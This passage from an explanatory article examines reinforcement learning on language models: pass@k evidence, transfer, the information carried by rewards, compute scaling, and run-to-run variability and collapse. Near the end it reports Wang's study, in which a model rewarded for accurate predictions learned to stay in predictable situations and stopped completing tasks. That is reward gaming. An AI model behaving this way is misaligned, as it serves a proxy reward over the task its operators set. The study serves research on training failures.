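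Ordinary RLVR did not always narrow the models' range in these experiments. Across the 15 combinations of model and test, it raised pass@256 in seven, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two. One model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7% without any teacher. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, but that rise is too large to dismiss easily. It suggests that the effect Yue's team found is common but not universal.

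### What this means for the largest models

These experiments do not settle what RL contributes to the frontier models of 2026. They used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion, and most of the tasks were school or competition problems with one short answer. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that RL might produce new abilities on a larger scale, or on tasks where the model acts repeatedly and receives the result of each action. In such tasks the model can learn things from its environment that were not in its pre-training text. Outside researchers cannot easily run the same test on the leading American models, because the developers do not release the pre-RL versions.

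The distinction between ability and reliability also becomes less sharp on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises per-step accuracy to 99%, the model will complete the task in 37% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but for practical purposes it could not do the whole task until RL made it more reliable.

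A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. A program can do this for a maths problem with a known solution. But a person who asks a question once gets one answer, so pass@1 is what matters to them. Irpan complained that deep RL seldom solved practical problems, and RL that only improves reliability still makes progress on that.

### Do the gains carry over to tasks without a checker?

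RLHF showed some transfer early on. Stiennon's models were trained on Reddit posts, but their summaries of news articles were almost as good as the human reference summaries. More than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning prompts were in English, yet it often followed instructions in other languages. It could also answer questions about code, which was rare in the data too. OpenAI illustrated these two InstructGPT abilities with selected examples and did not measure them.

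The stages of DeepSeek-R1 offer a useful comparison for RLVR. In the table, AIME and Codeforces have checkable answers, while AlpacaEval and ArenaHard estimate how much users would like the model's replies to open-ended requests.

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating readable reasoning | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% | 77.0% |
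| After RL on checkable problems | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| After more imitation | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| After RL on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% | 92.3% |

RL on checkable problems raised the score on AIME, a mathematics test, by 15 points. It raised AlpacaEval by less than 6 points and lowered ArenaHard by nearly 4. The large gains on open-ended requests came in the last stage, when training included such requests and a reward model to score them. On this evidence, a model that improves at mathematics through RL does not automatically write better replies to ordinary users. The gap was even clearer in R1-Zero, which nearly matched the finished model on AIME but scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval.

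Skills did carry over to other checkable tasks. The same stage of RL raised the score on a test of editing code in several programming languages from 6.7% to 25.6%, and on a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning from 74.1% to 83.8%. The training problems included programming and multiple-choice science questions, so these tests were fairly close to what the model had practised. One company's results with one model cannot show how far the gains would spread with more varied training.

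Developers can widen the range of tasks that a program can check, but some checks are difficult or slow. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to check whether they were correct. It did little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. R1 scored 49.2% on a standard test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. On AIME, where checking an answer means comparing two numbers, R1 scored twice as high as V3.

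## How much experience does reinforcement learning on language models need?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during its RL training. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about a century, working without a break. By this measure, RL still takes a huge amount of practice even after pre-training. Yet it often raises a pre-trained model's scores sharply within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. Much of the argument since 2025 has been about how both can be true, starting with how much a model can learn from a single answer.

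### Bits per episode

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used bits to compare pre-training with RL.

In pre-training, the model sees the correct token after each prediction. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each token. This falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits well into training, when it can guess a lot from context. Ord checked the 3-bit figure against rough estimates for GPT-4. Its roughly one trillion weights could store about 30 trillion bits, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

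In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit of information per episode. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, or a thirty-thousandth of what pre-training provides. The ratio is worse for agents, since Ord guessed that a model might need a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half. Writing tokens also takes more computer time than reading them, because a chip can process a whole passage at once in pre-training but has to generate an answer one token at a time.

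A pass-or-fail reward is worth a full bit only if the model had an even chance of passing. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel worked out how the comparison changes with the model's chance of success, p. To keep it simple, he treated the answer as a single token:

information from seeing the correct answer = −log₂ p

most information from a pass or fail = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the model is right 1% of the time. Seeing the correct answer gives it 6.6 bits of information. A pass also gives it 6.6 bits, but only about one attempt in a hundred passes, and a failure gives it almost none because failure was already 99% likely. Pass-or-fail feedback therefore gives it an average of 0.08 bits per attempt.

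| Chance of success | Bits from the correct answer | Most bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

RL catches up only when the model succeeds about half the time. This helps explain why self-play worked so well in Go, since an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%. It also explains why RL on language models first needed good pre-trained models.

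### Why so few bits can be enough

Ord warned that these numbers are upper bounds. A model may not learn all the information in a token, and much of what it does learn is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded, however, is nearly always useful.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, built on this reply in July 2026. He had at first accepted the argument from bits and was puzzled that RL worked anyway. His explanation is that pre-training supplies many bits about the wrong goal. A model that learns from a worked solution has to predict every word, so its weights also change to fit phrasing that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. The reward in RL carries very little information, but all of it is about success at the task.

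Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) had proposed a similar idea in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. If a model writes several answers to the same question, helpful features will tend to appear in the answers that get high reward. Irrelevant features will show no such pattern, so their effects cancel out over many answers. RL should then need to change much less in the model than imitation does. To test this, they froze a model with 7 billion weights and trained only a handful of new numbers, which adjusted the existing weights along fixed directions. The table gives the model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems, which was 76% before training.

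| Numbers trained | After RL | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold 208 bits. The training run covered 7,500 problems three times, with four answers each time, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The model needed very few of those bits to improve by 15 points.

The result is less dramatic than it looks, though. In a wider set of tests by Morris and colleagues, the same model scored 88.2% on these problems before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Most of the 15-point gain may therefore depend on how the test presents the questions and reads the answers. The average over six maths tests is better evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% when RL could change every weight, so the tiny update achieved about two-thirds of the gain. The model came from the Qwen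 family, which may have seen similar problems in pre-training, and Llama models needed larger updates. The imitation runs used solutions that the model had not written, and their unfamiliar style may have lowered its scores as much as the noise that Morris's team blames.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* tests the argument from bits with larger updates. LoRA trains a small add-on to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights unchanged. In supervised learning, small add-ons fell behind full training once the data exceeded what they could store. In RL on maths problems, even the smallest add-ons, with 3 million weights, did as well as full training. The company had expected this, because 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply at most 320,000 bits. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold from training on 5.3 million answers, which by the same count supplied at most 5.3 million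 bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

So Ord's arithmetic seems right about how little information RL provides, but it poorly predicts how much a pre-trained model improves. Millidge's explanation for this is plausible but less well tested. He says, for instance, that models improve less when they imitate their own successful answers than when they learn by policy gradient, even though imitation gives them a target for every token. That would be good evidence for his view, but he presents it as common experience and gives no measurements.

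Another possibility is that RL mostly has to choose among things the model can already do, which takes few bits. Picking one of eight known methods, for example, takes three bits. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods a 14-billion-weight model used before and after RL on maths problems, sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after RL used a method missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used a faster binary search. A method missing from 16 samples may only have been rare, so these results are consistent with both sides of the dispute over whether RL teaches new abilities.

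### Starting from nothing

Millidge accepts that if RL works because the model is already close to the right behaviour, it should fail when the model is far from it. A model with random weights would have to learn language from its rewards, which would take far more bits than the rewards supply. He thinks this is also why the Atari agents learned so slowly, since they had to learn both to see and to play from the score alone.

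Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested part of this prediction with chess, where they could vary the amount of pre-training. They trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights to predict moves in human games, then to imitate sequences of possible moves as a form of reasoning. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward only if every move was right.

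Models that predicted human moves better before RL also solved more puzzles after it. The rank correlation was 0.99 in magnitude at the largest amount of RL. Models with more pre-training also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL computation, while weakly pre-trained ones gained little. A language model with 1 billion weights showed the same pattern in mathematics when the amount of pre-training varied from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. These results support Millidge, but every model had some pre-training, so the experiment does not show what RL does without it.

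AlphaZero succeeded starting from random play, but it had two advantages over a language model with a pass-or-fail reward. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, and its search gave the network a training target for every move. RL can therefore work from scratch when the task supplies that much more information, but nobody has an equivalent for learning a language.

### What more computation buys

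Later in October 2025, Ord made a separate argument about computation, based on charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Making a model's reasoning 100 times as long typically raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. By his reading of the charts, the same rise through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much training computation. He combined this with estimates of how longer reasoning compares with more pre-training, and concluded that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pre-training, would require about a million times as much RL.

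Until then, increasing RL had added little to the total computation for training because RL started from almost nothing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pre-training computation. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. According to a chart from xAI, RL for Grok 4 took about as much computation as pre-training. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the computation for the whole training run by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by more than nine.

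The rise in compute follows from simple arithmetic, but the factor of a million is much less certain. It comes from multiplying several rules of thumb, one of them read from a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. A small error in any of them changes the result enormously. The factor is also based on comparing RL with longer thinking on problems where both can help, but RL may let a model solve problems that the earlier model could not solve however long it thought.

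Longer answers explain the poor returns better than the small number of bits per episode does. R1-Zero's answers lengthened steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times the steps. RL would then look half as effective on a chart that plots scores against the logarithm of computation. Developers could reduce this effect by limiting the length of answers. The small number of bits doesn't explain the slower progress, because if RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply.

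Khatri's team measured the returns directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours on individual graphics chips. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as RL computation C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, for example, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid, so most of the improvement comes within a ninefold increase in computation.

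The curves predicted later progress well. For a model with 8 billion weights, the first 50,000 hours of training predicted its scores up to 100,000 hours. The ceiling depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and allowing longer answers also raised it but slowed early progress. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-weight model's results with a sixth of the RL computation. Because RL computation does not improve ability at a single rate, it is risky to extend a trend from one company's charts by a factor of a million. The predictions were tested mainly on problems similar to the training problems, and over a doubling of computation.

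Cheng and colleagues tested how well such predictions work for other kinds of problem. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the computation. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. Scores kept rising in a straight line against the logarithm of computation when the training problems were all mathematical, but began to level off when some programming problems were mixed in. Meta had reported straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

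A company also has to decide how to divide its computation between pre-training and RL. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. Using more computation for RL therefore made sense only after enough pre-training. Chess puzzles are very different from the work of a frontier model, so the percentages themselves may not carry over.

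### Getting more from each problem

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at data instead of computation. They trained Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights on up to 50,000 maths problems. The share of test problems that a model got wrong, L, fell with the amount of training data, D, according to:

log L = −k · log D + E

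E depends on the model, and k measures how quickly the model learns. If k were 0.1, ten times as much data would remove about a fifth of the errors. Larger models had a higher k, so they learned more from the same problems, but the advantage grew slowly beyond 32 billion weights.

Researchers can also reuse problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found that repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times gave about as good a final result as using all-new problems. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted. In an experiment that Morris's team cites, RL even worked with a single training example under some conditions. But the model writes new answers each time it sees a problem, so reusing problems reduces the number that people have to supply, not the amount of practice.

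Developers can get more from the practice itself by choosing problems of the right difficulty. Khatri's team left out groups of answers that all passed or all failed, and stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the ceiling on the model's performance.

Developers can also make the feedback richer. A score for partial success can carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Written comments could carry much more. At 3 bits per token, a 20-token explanation of a mistake contains up to 60 bits. GEPA, for example, learns from written feedback instead of a score alone. Evolution strategies, the alternative to RL in the earlier experiments with random changes to the weights, use only a score for each answer, so richer feedback cannot explain their good results on some tasks.

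Complete solutions provide the most information, but more information does not always produce a better model. Cheng and colleagues trained models on 40,000 maths solutions written by a stronger Qwen model and compared them with models trained by RL. The RL runs produced about 1.6 million answers, which provided at most 1.6 million bits of information. The solutions contained far more, yet a Gemma model trained to imitate them got worse at every task they tested outside mathematics. A Qwen model, whose style was closer to that of the model that wrote the solutions, also got worse at many tasks but beat the RL versions on a test of graduate-level science.

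Ord predicted that RL would make models very good at what they practise without improving much else, because it provides too little information to teach a wide range of skills. In experiments by Tan's team, RL on mathematics barely improved programming and science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found some gains outside mathematics, but training on the same problems often had opposite effects on their Qwen and Gemma models. These results partly support Ord's prediction, but only for models that practised one or two subjects.

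### The gap between people and models

All these methods start from a model already trained on far more language than any person hears or reads. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is near the top of the range his figures allow. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the ratio would be 50,000.

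Patel thinks that even after pre-training, models still need more experience than people to learn a new skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes to teach a model one office skill, and the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

An essay on the forum LessWrong argued in 2026 that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. Its main point is that people bring prior knowledge to a new task, as Dubey's video-game experiments had shown. A child also learns words together with sights, sounds and actions. The essay estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a frontier model's training text contains. A language model with good prior knowledge can also learn quickly. For example, it can often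 use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once.

Patel answers the point about vision by saying that people born blind are just as intelligent. Steven Byrnes, who had questioned EfficientZero's two hours of practice, made the same objection. This shows that people do not need all that visual data, but it does not rule out experience of the world as an explanation, because blind children still spend years touching, moving and talking. Patel also doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good way of learning, or drives such as curiosity, which need much less space.

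The essay's next explanation is size. The brain has about 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have weights, and larger models need less data. Patel argues that this cannot explain much, using a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

error = E + a / Nᵅ + b / Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. When developers divide computation optimally between model size and data, the two fractions are similar in size. With an infinitely large model, the first fraction would be zero, so the second could almost double without increasing the error. Since β is about 0.28, D could then fall by a factor of eight or nine, which Patel rounds to ten. If the formula holds at such sizes, even unlimited weights would leave most of a gap of 50,000 or more.

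The rest may come from how models learn. RLHF and RLVR are model-free, so a language model does not practise on imagined experience as DreamerV3 does. Dreamer 4, its 2025 successor, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. Earlier methods used about 100 times as much data and did worse. Developers have also had little reason to save text while it was plentiful. Like Dreamer 4, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses extra computation to make up for missing data. It trains a model to write new documents related to those it already has. With models of 3 billion and 6 billion weights, this gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

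The essay argues convincingly that the raw ratio exaggerates the difference between people and learning algorithms, but less convincingly that known methods would close the gap. Byrnes replied that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author agreed that some ideas were still missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this.

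Patel concedes that companies may not need to close the gap if they can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. A billion-dollar training run spread over ten billion sessions would add ten cents to the price of each. Patel expects this to work for common office tasks, but less well for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He counts software engineering among those jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

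## Does the same training run give the same result twice?

Three of Irpan's ten pendulum runs failed. With so small a sample, and assuming every run had the same chance of failing, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even 7% would be worrying, because all ten runs used the same program and hyperparameters, and the pendulum is one of the easiest tasks in the field. Other researchers had measured the problem on harder tasks a few months earlier.

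### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, as someone comparing two algorithms would. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A standard statistical test put the probability of a difference this large at 0.16% if the groups really had the same average.

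That percentage overstates the problem, because ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways and the comparison shows only one of them. But a researcher who happened to get those two groups would have announced an improvement that did not exist. According to Henderson and colleagues, papers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best few of a larger number.

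Apart from the effect of seeds, the same algorithm scored very differently in different people's code. The table gives average scores over five seeds for three programs that implement TRPO and three that implement DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method. All used networks of the same size.

| Algorithm and simulated robot | First program | Second program | Third program |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, Hopper | 2,674 | 1,303 | 2,828 |
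| TRPO, HalfCheetah | 1,939 | 834 | 205 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 1,632 | 593 | 749 |
| DDPG, HalfCheetah | 4,198 | 2,771 | 1,573 |

The best program did between two and nine times as well as the worst. Anyone who wanted a new method to look good could therefore have compared it with a weak version of the old one, perhaps without realising that version was weak.

The choice of task mattered as much. Of four algorithms, DDPG had the highest average on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper and two other robots. The reverse was true of TRPO.

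Settings also interacted. PPO averaged 2,790 points on Hopper with a small network and 61 with a larger one. The larger network's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much on average, so it probably needed a different limit on update size. The scale of the rewards mattered too. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the numbers the network has to predict. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when Henderson's team multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01.

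### Why early luck lasts

Supervised learning has random seeds too, but every run trains on the same examples. An RL agent's early choices affect which examples it gets later.

The effect is easy to calculate for a simplified agent. Suppose it knows two equally good ways to start a swing and has a bag containing one token for each. On every attempt it draws a token, uses that method, earns a reward, then puts the token back and adds another of the same kind. After one attempt, the method it used has a two-in-three chance of being drawn again. After 100 attempts, either method's share of the tokens is equally likely to be anything from about 1% to 99%. If the agent tossed a coin each time instead, it would use each method between 40 and 60 times in 96% of runs.

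The imbalance does no harm while the two methods are equally good. But if one of them would lead to something much better with more practice, a run with an unlucky start may hardly ever practise it. Real algorithms weaken this effect by subtracting a baseline from the reward and by exploring deliberately, but they do not remove it, because the agent still learns most about the situations its current policy takes it to.

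### How many runs are enough?

In 2018 Cédric Colas, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer explained how to choose the number of seeds by power analysis, a standard method for planning experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ between two algorithms, at the usual 5% significance level, each algorithm needs roughly this many runs:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores across seeds. In Henderson and colleagues' results, PPO averaged 2,201 points on HalfCheetah with a standard deviation of about 720. Detecting a 20% improvement would take about 43 runs of each algorithm. With five runs of each, a researcher could reliably detect only an improvement of about 65% or more.

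Few laboratories could run every task 43 times. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed making better use of a few runs by combining results across tasks and reporting a range instead of a single figure. To find the range, a program redraws the runs for each game at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the range covers the middle 95% of the resulting scores. They also recommended the interquartile mean used in the Atari 100k comparisons. They ran several Atari 100k agents 100 times per game and found that some published conclusions had rested on differences too small to establish with the original number of runs.

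Better statistics help readers judge how far to trust a result, but they do not make training more reliable for an algorithm that fails on three seeds out of ten.

### Small details and general settings

Some of the unreliability came from details that papers hardly mentioned. In 2020 Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with its predecessor TRPO. The official explanation for PPO's better scores was its new way of limiting each update, but PPO programs also rescaled rewards, lowered the learning rate during training and set the initial weights in a particular way. They found that such details accounted for most of PPO's advantage. Without them PPO did about as well as TRPO, and adding them to TRPO raised it to roughly PPO's level.

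A Google team led by Marcin Andrychowicz then tested more than 50 design choices by training about 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. One of the most important was the policy before any training. Agents learned better if their first actions were close to zero in every situation, which designers can achieve by shrinking the initial weights of the last layer. This would have helped Irpan's spinning simulated arm.

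Findings like these let later researchers start from settings that usually work. DreamerV3 went further and used one set of hyperparameters for more than 150 tasks, including board-like puzzles, robot control and Minecraft. To handle different reward scales, its networks predict compressed versions of large numbers (1,000 becomes about 6.9), and its policy training divides returns by their typical range. Tasks with rewards in the thousands and tasks with rewards in single points then produce updates of similar size.

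DreamerV3 is good evidence that much of the hand-tuning of 2018 was avoidable, but it performs worse than specialised agents on some tasks. For example, agents such as BBF score higher on Atari 100k.

### Networks that stop learning

A run can also fail after a good start. One cause is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn new things. A common type of artificial neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training shifts the neuron's weights so that this input is always negative, its output and gradient are always zero, and ordinary training cannot adjust its weights any further. Very large weights and neurons that duplicate one another can also slow learning.

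RL is especially prone to this problem because the network's target keeps changing. As the policy improves, the agent meets new situations and the value of old ones changes, so the network has to keep relearning.

Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta demonstrated the effect with a long series of image-recognition tasks. A network that reached 89% accuracy on an early task reached only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a model with no hidden layers. The performance of a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO declined similarly when the ground's friction kept changing. They remedied the problem by regularly replacing a tiny fraction of the least useful neurons with new ones, and penalising large weights also helped.

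BBF's periodic resets address the same problem more drastically, but they depend on a replay memory. PPO has none, so it needs gentler methods.

### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

Even with these repairs, results do not transfer easily from one problem to another. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, blames researchers' habit of pursuing higher scores without specifying exactly what problem the agent is solving.

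Castro's example is Atari, where some games give the player several lives. Two widely used software libraries treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode by default, and two others do not. He found that this setting alone could greatly change DQN's score. The number of frames for which the emulator repeats each action could also do so, as could whether the agent had all 18 joystick commands or only those that do something in that game. Two people who both report "DQN on Atari" may therefore have trained it on different tasks. Even the comparison between DQN and Rainbow could change dramatically when he averaged over a different subset of games.

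Castro says that most, if not all, successful real-world uses of RL have needed a team of RL experts, which he takes as a sign that methods still do not transfer well. His experiments all used Atari, so they show only how fragile a ranking can be within one benchmark, not how often a method that wins on Atari fails on robots. DreamerV3's results are evidence against the most pessimistic answer, that it always fails.

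### Language models: the same starting point every time

In 2017 each RL run began with different random weights, which were a large source of chance. RL runs on a given language model all begin with the same trained weights, and the seed affects only the order of the problems and the answers the model samples.

Large models can give very consistent results. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming problems, using rewards that differed in how strictly they checked the programs' speed. They repeated three versions of the training with three random seeds each. With a 32-billion-weight model, the average scores on a programming test were 61.7% for one version and 61.6% for another, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points. For a 7-billion-weight model, the standard deviations were about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

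The standard deviation here was less than a hundredth of the average score, compared with about a third for PPO on HalfCheetah in 2017. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but a researcher with a 32-billion-weight model could detect a two-point improvement with only a few runs.

The total was steady, but some results within it varied. On hard problems, the model trained with the strictest reward gave wrong or crashing programs 49.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Two runs with the same score may therefore fail for different reasons.

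None of these 18 runs collapsed, but if they all had the same chance of collapse, that chance could still be as high as 15%. The models had learned to reason from worked examples before RL began, and the team used a low learning rate, so a less careful recipe might do worse.

### How much of the difference is in the test?

Some apparent differences between seeds come from the evaluation. A language model usually chooses its words at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. On a test with 30 problems and one answer to each, this randomness alone can give the score a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points.

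In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on lists of hard problems. Many training methods now choose problems by difficulty, so these lists influence which problems a model trains on. The team trained a half-billion-weight model with GRPO on 1,023 maths problems, using five seeds. They counted a problem as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts.

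To compare two lists, they divided the number of problems on both by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. With 32 attempts per problem, lists from different training seeds scored 0.751. Two lists from the same trained model, differing only in the sampled answers, scored 0.798. The disagreement was therefore 0.249 between seeds and 0.202 within one model, which means that resampling a single model reproduced about 81% of the apparent difference between seeds.

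For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 32 attempts, it has a 60% chance of solving the problem three times or fewer, which puts the problem on the list. Two evaluations of the same model will therefore disagree about that problem almost half the time.

Chakma and colleagues found that agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, which is common in training. They estimated that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts. Their 81% applies to which problems count as hard for one very small model, so it does not show how much of the variation in benchmark scores is measurement error. Still, it suggests that researchers should evaluate the same model twice before they attribute differences to the training seed.

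### When the seed decides everything

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found a much larger effect of the seed. He trained an 8-billion-weight model with GRPO to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. As well as learning from reward, the model learned to predict what it would observe next. Three runs with the same settings went in completely different directions:

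- One collapsed within 20 steps and never completed another task in the remaining 130.
- One reached a success rate of 71.9%, then fell to zero at around step 85.
- One failed completely for three evaluations in a row, recovered by itself, and finished at 85.0%. The same model without the extra prediction task reached 45.0%.

The last run had the study's best result for a model trained on correct predictions. A researcher who ran only that seed would have reported a gain of 40 points, while one who ran only the first would have called the method useless. Irpan described the same problem in his pendulum example, where the policy was far less capable.

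This is weak evidence about ordinary GRPO because the training included an extra prediction task. Without that task, three runs of a 4-billion-weight model finished at 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6%, a noticeable spread, but none collapsed. At 8 billion weights, halving the strength of the prediction task fixed the first failed seed.

Three seeds are also too few to show how common such failures are. If a training setup collapses in a third of runs, there is a 30% chance that three runs will all avoid collapse, and it takes eight runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

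Wang found a more predictable failure when he gave the model a small reward for better predictions instead. All eleven runs that kept this reward and used GRPO's normal calculation collapsed, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn prediction bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as those in a group where some attempts succeed. Making every bonus ten times smaller gives the same advantages. The model learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. When Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, the model's success rate returned to about the level of ordinary training.

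### Collapse on schedule

In other cases the seed makes almost no difference, because the settings already determine that the run will fail. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied a common way to save time, in which some chips generate answers while others update the model. The answers therefore come from a slightly old copy of the model, which the system replaces after every S updates.

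The researchers varied S and the learning rate while training two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, on maths problems. They defined a collapse as a sudden, severe drop in the average reward. Both models collapsed after the same numbers of updates:

| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | 160 | 160 |
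| 10⁻⁷ | No collapse | No collapse | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of S and the learning rate. Every run stayed stable when the product was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and every run collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled that number.

Song and colleagues repeated the last column with three seeds for the larger model. At each learning rate, all three runs collapsed in the same batch of answers. The team could locate a collapse only to the nearest 32 updates, so the runs may have collapsed at slightly different times within that margin. With slightly lower learning rates, all three seeds stayed stable for 500 updates, and single longer runs stayed stable for about 1,400.

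The team's explanation is that an update calculated from old answers pushes the model in a slightly wrong direction. If the error tends to reinforce the last few changes, the model keeps drifting until the old answers are no longer useful for guiding it. The experiments fit this explanation, but the team did not directly measure whether the error reinforces the drift.

A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a run is safe. With S at 32, reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ gave ten times as many updates that looked healthy before the same failure. The exact limits will differ for other models and training systems. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model lasted twice as long at the same learning rates. Many working systems also limit the age of answers or correct for it, and this experiment deliberately did neither.

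### Two programs that disagree about one model

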